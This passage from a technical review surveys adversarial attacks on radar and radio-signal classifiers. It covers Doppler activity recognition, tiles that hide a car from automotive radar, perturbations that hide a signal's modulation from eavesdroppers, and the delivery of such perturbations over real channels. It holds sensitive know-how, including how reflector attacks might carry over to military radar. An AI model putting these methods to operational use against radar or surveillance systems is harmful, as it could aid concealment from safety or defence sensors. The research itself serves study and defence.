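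The researchers first moved the start of the recording by up to 20 steps of about 4 to 8 milliseconds each and counted the worst result. They then used 20 steps of PGD to change each value in the plot by at most 0.1. For the transfer test, they attacked each network with adversarial examples made on the other.

They repeated the tests with a *cadence-velocity diagram*, which shows how strongly the signal at each Doppler frequency repeats at different rates. The diagram discards phase, which removes most of the information about when a movement began. The table gives accuracy for networks with ordinary training.

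| Input | Network | Clean | Worst time shift | PGD | PGD examples from the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency against time | A | 86% | 76% | 0% | 39% |
| Frequency against time | B | 89% | 77% | 0% | 41% |
| Cadence-velocity diagram | A | 88% | 85% | 58% | 85% |
| Cadence-velocity diagram | B | 85% | 86% | 27% | 79% |

A time shift can occur without an attacker because a radar may start recording at any point in a movement. An assessor should measure the shift's effect first and use it as a baseline. On the time-frequency plot, PGD fooled both networks for every recording, even though their training had included random noise as strong as the signal.

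Using the cadence-velocity diagram barely reduced clean accuracy and made transferred attacks much weaker. The direct comparison is less certain, because a change of 0.1 may be a different fraction of the signal in each kind of plot. PGD still fooled network B on most recordings, so the diagram alone is not a sufficient defence.

### What would have to move

These PGD attacks are digital, and many of the altered plots may not correspond to any possible echo. Each time slice in the plot comes from 64 consecutive radar samples and starts 16 samples after the previous one, so one sample affects up to four neighbouring slices. PGD, however, changes the slices independently. A more realistic test would perturb the radar samples and recompute the plot, or even perturb the motion itself.

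In another test, which is closer to a physical change, Czerkawski and colleagues shifted a recording of someone picking up an object by a constant Doppler frequency. Both networks became highly confident that the person was walking. Pulling the person along on a trolley at a steady speed would have a similar effect. Conversely, a network that relies on overall speed may fail to recognize walking on a treadmill, because the person doesn't move toward or away from the radar overall.

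Finer changes require something on the target to vibrate or rotate. If a small reflecting plate vibrates at 50 Hz and moves 1 mm each way, it adds lines 50 Hz above and below its main echo. At a wavelength of 3 cm, each line has about 20% of the amplitude that the plate's echo would have if the plate were still. Stronger vibration adds further lines at multiples of 50 Hz. The attacker can choose the rate and size of the vibration, but can't set each value in the plot independently because these two choices determine all the lines together. A drone's operator might alter the rotor speed or coat the blades, but only in ways that still let the drone fly.

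Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a metasurface with no moving parts to imitate the changes that a real movement causes in a radio channel. They recorded those changes, trained a model of how the metasurface's settings affected the channel, and searched for a sequence of settings to recreate them. In a measured test on indoor wireless sensing, a classifier trained only on real movements identified the imitation as the intended activity 58% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker had an antenna near the receiver to calibrate the metasurface but knew nothing about the classifier.

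Their attack is closer to a decoy than to an adversarial example because it is meant to reproduce all the evidence of another event. Even a perfect classifier would give the wrong answer if the copy were exact. The room had to be still during the attack, and the panel could add signals but not remove existing ones. Hiding a walking person is therefore harder than faking one in an empty room.

### Measured attacks on automotive radar

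Car radars are cheap and easy to buy, so researchers have tested physical attacks on real ones. These radars use millimetre waves, typically at 24 or 77 GHz.

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked a commercial 24 GHz radar with passive tags made of absorbing foam, tin foil or copper wire. They used a simulator to choose each tag's material, shape and position. In tests across 20 environments, with the obstacle normally 4 m away, the tags changed the range reading in 97% of trials, the angle in 96% and the speed in 91%. A range attack counted as successful if the error exceeded 0.9 m or the radar missed the object. Tags placed by intuition succeeded in under 5% of trials for range and angle, although the researchers made only two such attempts per setting.

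MetaWave corrupts measurements before any classifier uses them, so it is not strictly an adversarial example. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) notes that the attacker has to tune the tags offline for a specific static scene.

In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) attacked a neural network that locates and labels road users, a target closer to the classifiers this report covers.

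The RODNet network takes maps of echo strength by distance and angle as input. Zhu and colleagues covered small 3D-printed bases with steel foil tiles, 3 cm on a side, and tilted each tile to control how much of the radar wave it returned. Two of these objects, with a total area of 0.06 m², were enough to hide a parked car. The researchers disguised them as advertising signs.

They then drove a car with a 77 GHz radar toward the parked one, from 20 m away to 2 m, ten times in each of four places. The network detected the parked car in 95% of 2,243 frames without the objects and in 7% of 2,316 frames with them. The objects hid the car in every frame beyond 8 m and in 80% of frames at shorter distances. The same objects hid a different model of sedan in 88% of frames.

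The controls make this result more informative than most:

| Method | Total area | Frames in which the car was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two metal boards, random tilt and position | 0.12 m² | 7% |
| Two metal boards, optimised | 0.11 m² | 30% |
| Tiled objects, general-purpose search | 0.14 m² | 43% |
| Tiled objects, TileMask's own search | 0.06 m² | 93% |

Random metal caused no more errors than the network ordinarily makes, so the effect comes from the design. The design works partly as conventional stealth, because tilted metal deflects the wave away from the radar. Simple shaping achieved 30% with the optimised boards, but the gap between the last two rows shows how much the search method matters, so a better search might have improved the boards too.

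Zhu and colleagues designed the objects with full knowledge of RODNet. Against three other networks, the same objects succeeded in 50% to 72% of frames. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) cautions that the method may not work against detectors that don't use neural networks.

Active attacks also now need less advance knowledge. *MadRadar* presents a system, demonstrated on real hardware, that estimates an automotive radar's settings in real time, then adds, removes or moves detections. Like MetaWave, it targets detections rather than a classifier's labels.

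### What carries over to military radar

TileMask provides evidence that a simulation can predict a measured attack. Its success rate was 92% across 200 simulated scenes and 93% on the road, in places that had not been used to design the attack. This makes simulated reflector attacks on other radars more credible, if the simulations are equally complete. For example, TileMask's simulation removes surfaces hidden by the added objects, while the SAIPAS simulation of SAR reflectors leaves out shadowing.

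Objects of the same size would reflect differently at 10 GHz. At 77 GHz, a 3 cm tile is nearly eight wavelengths across and reflects in a fairly narrow beam, but at 10 GHz it is only one wavelength across and scatters much more widely. To keep the same beam, each tile would have to be about 23 cm wide, and the two objects together would cover about 3.6 m² instead of 0.06 m².

The geometry also differs, since the test car approached from behind along a road, whereas a military radar may view a vehicle from any side and from above. An attacker can also buy the same car and study its software, which is rarely possible with a military classifier. TileMask made a network miss a car, but it did not make the network report a chosen type of vehicle, which would be a harder test of control over the echo.

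## Designing perturbations against modulation recognition

An eavesdropper has to know a radio signal's modulation to read the message. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) divides interception into four steps: tune to the frequency, detect a signal, extract its features, and demodulate it into bits. Modulation recognition is part of the third step. If it fails, the eavesdropper is unlikely to decode the message or to choose a jamming signal that suits the modulation. Encryption protects the bits, but cheap devices may lack the computing power to encrypt them strongly, and hiding the modulation adds another barrier.

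A sender who hides its modulation must fool the eavesdropper's classifier and still let the intended receiver decode the message, often with an ordinary radio that has no information about the perturbation. A hostile transmitter has an easier problem because it does not need to deliver a message, and research on attacking modulation classifiers began with this case.

### The first attacks

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a convolutional network trained on the 11 modulations of RML2016.10a. A single gradient step usually goes all the way to the permitted limit, even if a smaller one would do. Their algorithm looks for the smallest step that works:

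1. For each class, compute the gradient of the loss for that label and scale it to norm 1.
2. Move the signal against this gradient by half the permitted norm. If the label is still correct, search the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. Keep halving the range until it is small enough.
3. Compare the norms found for all the classes and use the smallest.

Finding each norm to within 1% of the limit takes seven halvings, so one signal needs 11 gradients and 77 classifications. The result may not be the smallest possible perturbation, because each search follows one straight line from the clean signal.

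When the perturbation was as strong as the receiver's noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios tested. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still lowered accuracy considerably. But the attacker had to know the network and the exact received signal, including its noise, and align every sample of the perturbation with that signal.

Sadeghi and Larsson then removed these requirements one at a time. To avoid needing the signal, they built a universal perturbation from a small sample of inputs, 50 in their timing test. They computed the loss gradient for each input, scaled it to norm 1 and stacked the results n₁ to n_N as the rows of a matrix. The perturbation is

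r = p · v₁

where p is the permitted norm and v₁ is the matrix's *first principal component*, the unit vector v that maximises Σ(nᵢ·v)². This is the direction that the gradients have most in common. The square makes v₁ and -v₁ equally good solutions, although one may raise the loss where the other lowers it, so anyone repeating the test should try both signs.

This perturbation halved the network's accuracy at a PSR of -10 dB and lowered it far more than Gaussian noise of the same power did. It also fooled the network more often than a perturbation from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm, and took 0.3 seconds to compute instead of 20 to 30.

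To model an attacker who has the training data but not the network, they designed the perturbation on a surrogate with a different architecture and shifted it in time by a random amount. It remained almost as effective. The shift was circular, so samples pushed off one end of the 128-sample window came back at the other. A transmitter that repeats the same pattern without pause would produce this effect whenever the receiver starts recording. This solves the timing problem for a universal perturbation, but not for the input-specific ones that Flowers and colleagues found to be sensitive to a shift of four samples.

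### Keeping the message readable

*Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker steers the classifier away from the true label while keeping the bit error rate and radiated power below set limits. The formulation covers both a sender that alters its own waveform and a transmitter that disturbs another's. Attacks with full knowledge of the classifiers cut accuracy by up to a factor of three in tests that included a 24-modulation dataset. The black-box version learns from whether the receiver acknowledges a transmission, feedback that a silent eavesdropper does not provide.

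Hameed and colleagues worked out the sender's version in more detail. The sender encodes its bits w with modulation s to get the signal x, adds a perturbation δ, and scales the sum by α so that the total power stays the same:

x′ = α(x + δ)

The intended receiver gets x′ + z₁ and the eavesdropper gets x′ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are separate channel noise. Because the sender cannot know z₂ in advance, Hameed and colleagues treat Sadeghi and Larsson's approach, which perturbs the signal after the noise has been added, as an unattainable best case.

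Their simplest method uses PGD on the clean transmitted signal. In simulation, with a perturbation holding about 7% of the signal's energy (a PSR of -11.5 dB) and an SNR of 20 dB, it had very different effects on the eight modulations:

| Modulation | What carries the data | Correctly classified without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSK | Frequency | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | Frequency | 100% | 96% |
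| BPSK | Two phases | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | Four phases | 99.6% | 7% |
| 8PSK | Eight phases | 98.6% | 2% |
| PAM4 | Four amplitudes | 100% | 10% |
| QAM16 | 16 combinations of amplitude and phase | 48% | 38% |
| QAM64 | 64 such combinations | 53% | 38% |

The eavesdropper's average accuracy fell from 87% to 33%, but the perturbation gave almost no protection to CPFSK signals. Random noise of the same size barely affected the eavesdropper. A perturbation designed on a separately trained copy of the classifier worked about as well as the white-box one at medium SNR, but less well at high SNR.

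The effect on bit errors is just as uneven. In a test with the classifier trained at 10 dB, BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no errors after decoding, even when the perturbation's norm was doubled. QAM64 had many errors, more than any other modulation, for one of the smallest gains in concealment. To the intended receiver, the perturbation resembles noise 11.5 dB below the signal, so a link with a 20 dB signal-to-noise ratio behaves roughly like one at 11 dB. At that level the receiver can still easily distinguish four widely spaced phases, but not 64 closely packed points. A better channel cannot remove these errors because the sender adds the perturbation itself.

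Hameed and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this cost. One adds a penalty for bit errors, so that the sender maximises the average over the noise of

L(θ, x′ + z₂, s) - λ · e(x′ + z₁, w)

where L is the eavesdropper's classification loss, e is the receiver's bit error rate and λ sets the weight of the errors. The error rate moves in jumps, because a bit is either right or wrong, and so has no usable gradient. Hameed and colleagues estimate one by nudging the signal in 400 random directions and counting how the errors change. The other method removes from each attack step the part that would change the error rate. If g is the attack's gradient and d is the unit vector along which errors rise fastest, the step follows

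g - (g·d)d

When λ was large and the SNR was at least 12 dB, both methods fooled the classifier about as often as plain PGD and caused far fewer bit errors. QAM64 still had more errors than it would without a perturbation. To save computing time, the researchers estimated errors over 100 blocks of signal at once. A real sender doing the same would have to delay its message until all 100 blocks were ready.

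### Paying with data rate

*Error-correcting codes* add redundant bits that let a receiver repair some errors. Hameed and colleagues first used a rate-2/3 code, which sends three bits for every two bits of data. Changing to rate 1/2 reduced the data the link carried by 25%, but the penalty method then left no errors in QAM64 at an SNR of 16 dB or more, and the eavesdropper's accuracy also fell.

The spare error correction also lets the sender use a larger perturbation, which helps against a better-trained eavesdropper. A classifier trained on signals at many noise levels, starting with the clean ones, could identify over 60% of signals even in the unattainable best case for the sender. With the lower code rate, the sender could use perturbations strong enough to reduce that classifier's accuracy without a large rise in bit errors. However, a sender willing to give up a quarter of its data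 rate could also use the extra redundancy to transmit at lower power, and a fair test would include that option.

PGD has to run afresh for every block of signal, which is a heavy load for a small radio. DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, instead trained a small network that takes in the clean signal and puts out the altered one in a single pass. Its training loss has three parts:

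L = α · L_adv + β · L_comm + γ · L_pwr

L_adv is -log(1 - p), where p is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation. L_comm is the bit error rate multiplied by the distance between the original and altered symbols. The distance provides a gradient, which the error rate lacks. L_pwr is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's. The weights add up to 1, and the sender sets them to trade off the three losses. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced bit errors, but the eavesdropper recognised more signals.

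DelVecchio and colleagues tested whether a network that alters a signal to fool an eavesdropper's modulation classifier can learn to exploit an error-correcting code without being told how the code works. They used a Hamming code, which turns every four data bits into seven and can correct one error in each group. With QPSK, a network trained on coded signals reached an error rate of one bit in 1,000 at an SNR about 1.5 to 2 dB lower than a network trained without the code. Some of that gain could come from the code alone, but the network trained on coded signals still performed about 25% better when both networks were given coded signals. This suggests that it had learned to put its changes where the code could repair them. The eavesdropper's accuracy rose slightly at some noise levels. The simulation included random timing offsets at the eavesdropper, but the sender trained against the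 eavesdropper's actual classifier.

### Why the perturbation's spectrum matters

An earlier version of that network, from 2019, put much of its perturbation at frequencies outside the signal's band. The intended receiver filters out those frequencies, so the perturbation there doesn't harm the message, but an eavesdropper that records a wider band feeds it into the classifier. This method fails if the eavesdropper filters too. DelVecchio and colleagues' version moved most of the perturbation into the band and kept the total power unchanged, whereas the 2019 version had raised it by 8 to 10%.

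Ordinary gradient attacks leak energy outside the signal's band because they change each sample separately. This creates abrupt jumps between neighbouring samples, which contain high frequencies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) measured this leakage in *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, using simulated signals sampled eight times per symbol. Between a quarter and a third of the energy of FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations lay outside the band. Noise spread evenly across the recorded frequencies would have had about three quarters of its energy there, so gradient attacks do concentrate their energy in the band to some extent. Even so, an operator looking at the spectrum could see energy where a normal transmission has almost none.

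One attack confines the perturbation almost entirely to a chosen frequency band by searching over frequencies instead of samples. It starts with random values at the frequencies inside the band and zeros everywhere else, then converts this spectrum to a waveform with an inverse Fourier transform and adds it to the signal. It computes how the loss changes with each value in the spectrum, adjusts the values and repeats. About 1% of the perturbation's energy lay outside the band, and nearly all of that came from a step that clips the waveform to its permitted size.

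Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, tested the method further on RML2016.10a. With 100 steps, it reduced a network's accuracy, averaged over all noise levels, to 15.9%, compared with 20.4% for PGD with 10 steps. PGD reached 17.7% with 30 steps, while the new method reached only 36.2% with 40, so its advantage is small and takes many more steps to achieve. Its perturbations also transferred poorly, with accuracy of 5% to 14% on the network used to design them and 26% to 41% on four others. Designing them on several networks in turn improved transfer enough to beat PGD, but required 765 gradient calculations per signal.

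These versions edit the received samples directly. To make perturbations that a real sender could use, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to produce *class-universal* perturbations, each meant for any signal of one modulation. The sender knows its own modulation, so it can prepare a library of perturbations in advance and add the matching one to its signal as it transmits. The generator was trained through a simulated radio channel. This precaution matters because a perturbation designed for the path to one receiver does not fool a classifier at another, according to *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). The library did better than a single universal perturbation but worse than FGSM or PGD applied to each signal. About 8% of its perturbation energy was out of band, compared with at least 44% for the other methods,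 and all of the methods had only a small effect on bit errors.

### What a filter does to an attack

In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured how attacks perform when the eavesdropper filters the signal before classifying it. They attacked a ResNet18 network trained on 26 modulations, at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of -20 dB. Their own attack multiplies the gradient by the filter's response at every step, then keeps only the parts of the perturbation where the classifier's attention is highest.

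| Attack | Fooling rate without filter | Fooling rate after filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner (seeks the smallest change that works) | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% |
| Wen and colleagues' attack | 92.8% | 90.2% |

The filter reduced the first four perturbations' power relative to the signal by only 25% to 31% but cut their success by more than half, so lost power alone is unlikely to explain these falls. The classifier apparently relied heavily on the frequencies the filter removed. The sender does not need the exact filter, since the attack still succeeded on 88% to 90% of signals with four filter types and three bandwidths. The sender can estimate the band from its own signal.

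Wen and colleagues describe a transmitter, but they added the perturbation to stored signals that already contained noise and fading, so the test was digital, with a filter included. They also report no bit error rates. A perturbation that passes the eavesdropper's filter will also pass the intended receiver's, so it may corrupt the message as well as fool the eavesdropper.

### Disguise without a perturbation

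Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, object that small perturbations inevitably add bit errors and do little against classifiers built on hand-designed features. Hameed and colleagues' results do not fully support the second claim, because their perturbations gave similar results against a decision tree that used such features. Wang and Wang instead propose changing the modulation itself, which requires no knowledge of the eavesdropper's classifier.

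To make QPSK look like 16QAM, the sender replaces each QPSK symbol with one of the four 16QAM points in the same quadrant, chosen at random. If all four points are equally likely, the signal has the statistics of genuine 16QAM. Four deep-learning classifiers identified this signal as QPSK less often as the SNR rose, and their accuracy eventually fell to zero. Unequal probabilities disguise the signal less well. The intended receiver needs a modified decoder that ignores the position within the quadrant. Its bit error rate lies between those of QPSK and 16QAM.

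Because the imitation is statistically exact, a better classifier would not detect it. However, the wrong label protects the message less than it seems to, because an eavesdropper who demodulates the signal as 16QAM still learns each symbol's quadrant, which encodes the message. The message then stays secret only if the eavesdropper doesn't realise this or the sender changes how it groups the points, which Wang and Wang suggest it could do during the transmission.

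The reverse disguise makes a complex modulation look simpler by encoding some of the data in each symbol's duration. Sixteen phases become nine symbols, each lasting one or two periods. If the original symbols are equally common, each takes 1.5 periods on average and the data rate falls by a third. At high SNR the message had fewer errors than without the disguise, but at low SNR it had more, because misjudging one duration disrupts the decoding of the symbols after it.

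A sender with three antennas can hide its modulation from an eavesdropper without modifying the intended receiver. Each antenna transmits a four-point signal, and the three add up to 16QAM at the intended receiver. In simulation, this defeated three classifiers with hand-designed features, even when the eavesdropper separated the antennas' signals. Those classifiers only had to choose between 4QAM and 16QAM, so the result is weak evidence for how the method would perform against classifiers that consider more modulations.

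### Newer classifiers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues list recurrent networks, transformers and Mamba models among the designs now used on communication or radar signals. Transformers, which weigh every part of a signal against every other part, have received the most attention in recent attack tests. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers white-box attacks on a transformer, using PGD and two other gradient methods. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), perturbations transferred well to one transformer from two surrogate transformers with different sizes and numbers of layers.

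The attacks have changed less than the classifiers. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still tests with Sadeghi and Larsson's principal-component perturbation, along with FGSM, a momentum method and Carlini-Wagner. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) adds OFDM signals, which divide data among many narrow frequency channels, but again gives the attacker full knowledge of the model. These papers mainly propose defences. Older attacks are convenient for comparing defences but are a weak test of safety, especially since *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) warns that networks trained to resist particular attacks often fail against unfamiliar ones.

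Developers are also beginning to build wireless foundation models, single large networks that serve many radio tasks. Because the tasks share one internal representation of the signal, a perturbation aimed at modulation recognition might also disrupt other tasks, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026). Anyone assessing such a model should test each perturbation on every task the model performs.

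## Sending the perturbation over a real radio channel

A perturbation sent by radio reaches the classifier in a different form from the one the attacker computed. The path weakens it and turns its phase, noise covers it, and the receiver starts recording at a moment the attacker cannot choose. If one transmitter disturbs another's signal, the receiver's nth sample is roughly

z[n] = hₜ x[n] + hₐ e^(j2πνn) δ[n − τ] + w[n]

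Here x is the signal, δ the perturbation and w the noise. The complex numbers hₜ and hₐ give the strength and phase of the two paths. τ is the timing error in samples, and ν is the frequency difference between the two transmitters as a fraction of the sample rate. The receiver then filters the sum.

A sender that perturbs its own signal does not have to transmit the perturbation over a separate path, but it still has to deal with noise, an unknown starting point and tuning errors in the eavesdropper's receiver.

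### Noise, timing and tuning errors

Flowers and colleagues simulated these three effects one at a time, using FGSM with full knowledge of a convolutional network. They started from the digital attack on 11 modulations that reduced accuracy to below the 9% expected by chance at a PSR of -10 dB.

At that PSR, the attack's step size ε is 0.079, about 11 times the 0.007 used in a well-known attack on a photograph of a panda. But the photograph had at least 196,608 numbers to change and the radio signal only 256, so the radio attack had far fewer small changes to add up.

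Flowers and colleagues also trained copies of the network on recordings of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest recordings gave the best accuracy. Once the PSR exceeded -15 dB, the order reversed and the shortest recordings did best. A longer recording helps the classifier against noise but also contains more of the perturbation.

Noise added after the perturbation can undo its effect. For one two-phase (BPSK) signal with a PSR of -10 dB, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to restore the correct label on average. One example of each of three other modulations stayed misclassified. In larger tests of 10,000 trials per noise level, noise weakened the attack for three of the four modulations. This kind of attack therefore works best on an eavesdropper with good reception, such as one close to the sender.

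The sender also pays for the attack in bit errors at its own receiver:

| Modulation | PSR | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Cost to the sender's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | -8 dB | Near 0% with a strong signal, 20% at Eₛ/N₀ = 10 dB | About 2 dB more power |
| BPSK | -4 dB | Near 0% | About 4 dB more power |
| 8PSK | -8 dB or higher | Below 20% | Bit errors even without noise, so the link needs error correction |
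| 16QAM | 0 dB | Higher than on a plain noisy signal with as many bit errors | About 25% of bits wrong even without noise |

For QPSK, bringing the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% took about 4 dB more power. With a strong enough signal (Eₛ/N₀ above 15 dB), BPSK could carry even the -4 dB perturbation with no noticeable rise in bit errors.

The next test shifted the start of the eavesdropper's recording. The sender computes its perturbation in blocks of 128 samples, so a shifted recording contains the end of one block and the beginning of the next, and every value reaches the wrong input of the network. At a PSR of -12 dB, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, restored about 20% of accuracy. Shifts longer than a full symbol weakened the attack only slightly more.

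Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, by contrast, kept nearly all of its effect when they shifted it by a random amount. The two findings are compatible because FGSM follows the gradient for one recording, while a universal perturbation has to work on many. In Flowers and colleagues' BPSK example, the FGSM changes were most visible around the centres of the symbols, and a shift of half a symbol puts those changes in the wrong places. The recordings used for a universal perturbation probably start at different points within a symbol, so it cannot depend on one alignment.

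A universal perturbation is also weaker than FGSM at the same PSR of -10 dB, and it may be less robust to noise. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) applied several kinds of perturbation and then added increasing amounts of noise. The universal perturbations eventually did no more harm than noise alone. PGD perturbations, which are made for each signal, still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

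An attacker could instead detect the start of each packet and synchronize the perturbation with it. The perturbation then misses the beginning of the packet, as *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) found in tests on transmitter identification.

Tuning errors had a smaller effect than timing errors. Flowers and colleagues used a network trained on frequency errors of up to 1% of the sample rate, so such errors did not reduce its accuracy on clean signals. An error of 0.1% weakened the attack because it rotates the signal's phase by 46° over 128 samples, and the sender had computed the perturbation for a signal without that rotation.

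### When the perturbation takes its own path

A separate attacker must deal with fading, in which reflected copies of a signal reinforce or cancel one another. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker whose signal fades at random and weakens with distance on its way to the receiver. They first tried Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box attack, which ignores these effects, and at low power it barely reduced the network's accuracy.

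An attacker who knows the path can correct for it. Let g[n] be the perturbation that should arrive and h[n] the path's gain at sample n. Kim and colleagues compared three things the attacker could transmit, each scaled to the same total power:

- g/h, which cancels the path exactly, so the perturbation arrives in the intended shape.
- h\*g/(|h|² + λ), which comes as close to that shape as the power limit allows. The star marks the complex conjugate, which cancels the path's phase, and λ depends on the power limit.
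- h\*g, which corrects the phase and puts most of the power where the path is strongest.

Exact cancellation wastes power. Suppose g has two equal entries and the path's gains are 1 and 0.1. Cancelling the path puts 99% of the power into the weaker sample, and the effect on a linear score is only a fifth of what h\*g achieves. Matching h\*g would take 14 dB more power. For a linear score, no transmission of equal power does better than h\*g. In the simulation on a real network, h\*g also beat cancellation, and its untargeted version was the strongest attack at most power levels.

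All three methods require the attacker to know the classifier, the exact received signal and the path's gain at every sample, and to transmit in step with the signal. Kim and colleagues relaxed these requirements one by one. An attacker who knows the signal but only the statistical distribution of the path can draw many random paths, compute a perturbation for each, and transmit the first principal component of those perturbations. This was less effective than a universal perturbation built from 40 recorded signals by an attacker who knew the exact path but not the exact signal.

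A classifier with a linear score illustrates the likely reason. If the path's phase is equally likely to take any value, a fixed perturbation raises the correct label's score as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero. A network with ten possible wrong labels gives the attacker more chances to cause an error, but the perturbation still loses most of the advantage of careful design.

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, the longer study by the same team, also tested an attacker who did not know the network and used a surrogate instead. When the surrogate had the same design but different training data, the attack did about as well as the one that knew only the path's distribution. With one extra layer in the surrogate, the attack at high power did only about as well as one that ignores the path. The study also designed a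 single perturbation that worked against two receivers at once, but the attacker had to know both paths.

How an attacker would learn its path depends on the receiver. Radios usually measure a path from a signal the other end sends, or from a report the other end sends back. A two-way radio may provide one of these, but a silent surveillance receiver provides neither, so the results with limited knowledge apply to it. Measurements also go out of date. At 5 GHz, an attacker approaching the receiver at 10 m/s reverses the phase of its path in 3 milliseconds.

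Fading does not remove the threat completely. Restuccia and colleagues obtained their threefold cut in modulation-classification accuracy without fading. In a fading channel with a strong path, their white-box attacker still halved the accuracy by repeating a short jamming sequence that did not line up exactly with the signal.

### Several antennas

An attacker with several antennas may have a strong path from one while the path from another fades. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with a fixed power budget. Several independent attackers with one antenna each did no better than a single attacker. One attacker with two antennas did much better if it sent each sample through the antenna with the stronger path at that instant. Adding more antennas helped further, mostly at low power.

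That method needs path gains that change from one sample to the next. At a million samples per second, a recording of 128 samples lasts 0.13 milliseconds, and many real paths hardly change in that time, so the same antenna would be best throughout. In the simulation, choosing one antenna for the whole recording helped only slightly.

Coordinated antennas might still do better than these results suggest. For a linear score, the best strategy is to transmit from both antennas at once, with the phases aligned and more power on the stronger path. Kim and colleagues tested a similar method and found it no better than one antenna. However, their weights divide the amplitude between the antennas, not the power, so with two equally good paths the published algorithm uses only half of the permitted power.

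### Trials with real transmitters

Sandler and colleagues tested universal perturbations with two software-defined radios, which can transmit any waveform a computer supplies. The radios operated at 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. They stood 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart in direct view of each other. One further test placed them 16 feet apart without a direct view.

The sender used class-universal perturbations, a separate one for each modulation. In simulation, these worked better than a single perturbation for all modulations. At low power they also worked better than PGD, which suggests that the PGD attack was poorly tuned, because a perturbation made for one signal should do at least as well as a fixed pattern. Both kinds of universal perturbation pushed most signals towards one or two modulations, so the sender had little control over which wrong label the classifier chose.

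Sandler and colleagues found that their perturbation worked well over a real channel only when they rotated the training signals by random phases while designing it. This step accounts for the unknown phase that weakened the attacks in Kim and colleagues' simulations.

The first radio trial sent the signal and perturbation from the same antenna. At 4 feet, the network was 5.4% less accurate than in simulation on clean signals and 3.7% less accurate on perturbed ones, so the attack was no less effective over the air. Moving to 16 feet weakened the signal by 11.8 dB but changed accuracy by less than 1%. In free space, quadrupling the distance weakens a signal by 12 dB, so reflections in the room probably had little influence. The PSR stayed the same because the signal and perturbation weakened equally.

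As controls, Sandler and colleagues also transmitted Gaussian noise of equal power and a copy of the perturbation with its samples in random order. Neither lowered accuracy substantially, so the perturbation's effect came from the order of its samples rather than its power.

The researchers counted bit errors on 16 modulations of their own, with a perturbation 14 dB below the signal. It caused less than 1% more bit errors than Gaussian noise of the same power. This figure understates the errors added by disguising the signal, because the noise also causes errors that a clean signal would not have. A sender deciding whether to use a perturbation needs the comparison with a clean signal for its own modulation, because denser modulations had more errors.

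In the last trial, one radio transmitted and received the signal while the other transmitted the perturbation, with random delays between the two. The attack was only moderately less effective than when one device sent both. This measurement supports Sadeghi and Larsson's finding that universal perturbations still work when shifted in time. Sandler and colleagues suggest that drone swarms could use this kind of cover.

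A cable kept the two radios' clocks at the same frequency, so only the perturbation's timing was unsynchronised. Without the cable, a clock difference of two parts per million would put the transmitters' frequencies 10 kHz apart at 5 GHz. At 10 million samples per second, that is 0.1% of the sample rate, the same error that weakened Flowers and colleagues' attack. Over the classifier's 1,024-sample input, the perturbation's phase would rotate through a full circle relative to the signal. Sandler and colleagues did not study frequency errors, so their trial does not show whether the attack would survive them.

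The short range also helped the attack by keeping noise low. If an eavesdropper receives the signal at an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 14 dB below the signal is 4 dB weaker than the noise. In the simulations, universal perturbations lost their effect as noise increased, so they may fail at distances where PGD would still work.

Filtering could weaken the attack further, as Wen and colleagues found for perturbations designed without accounting for it. With four samples per symbol, most of the signals filled only about a third of the recorded band, so an eavesdropper could filter out the rest.

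*Low-Interception Waveform* (2022) also reports a hardware test on modulation recognition, in which small perturbations reduced a leading classifier's accuracy to about 15%.

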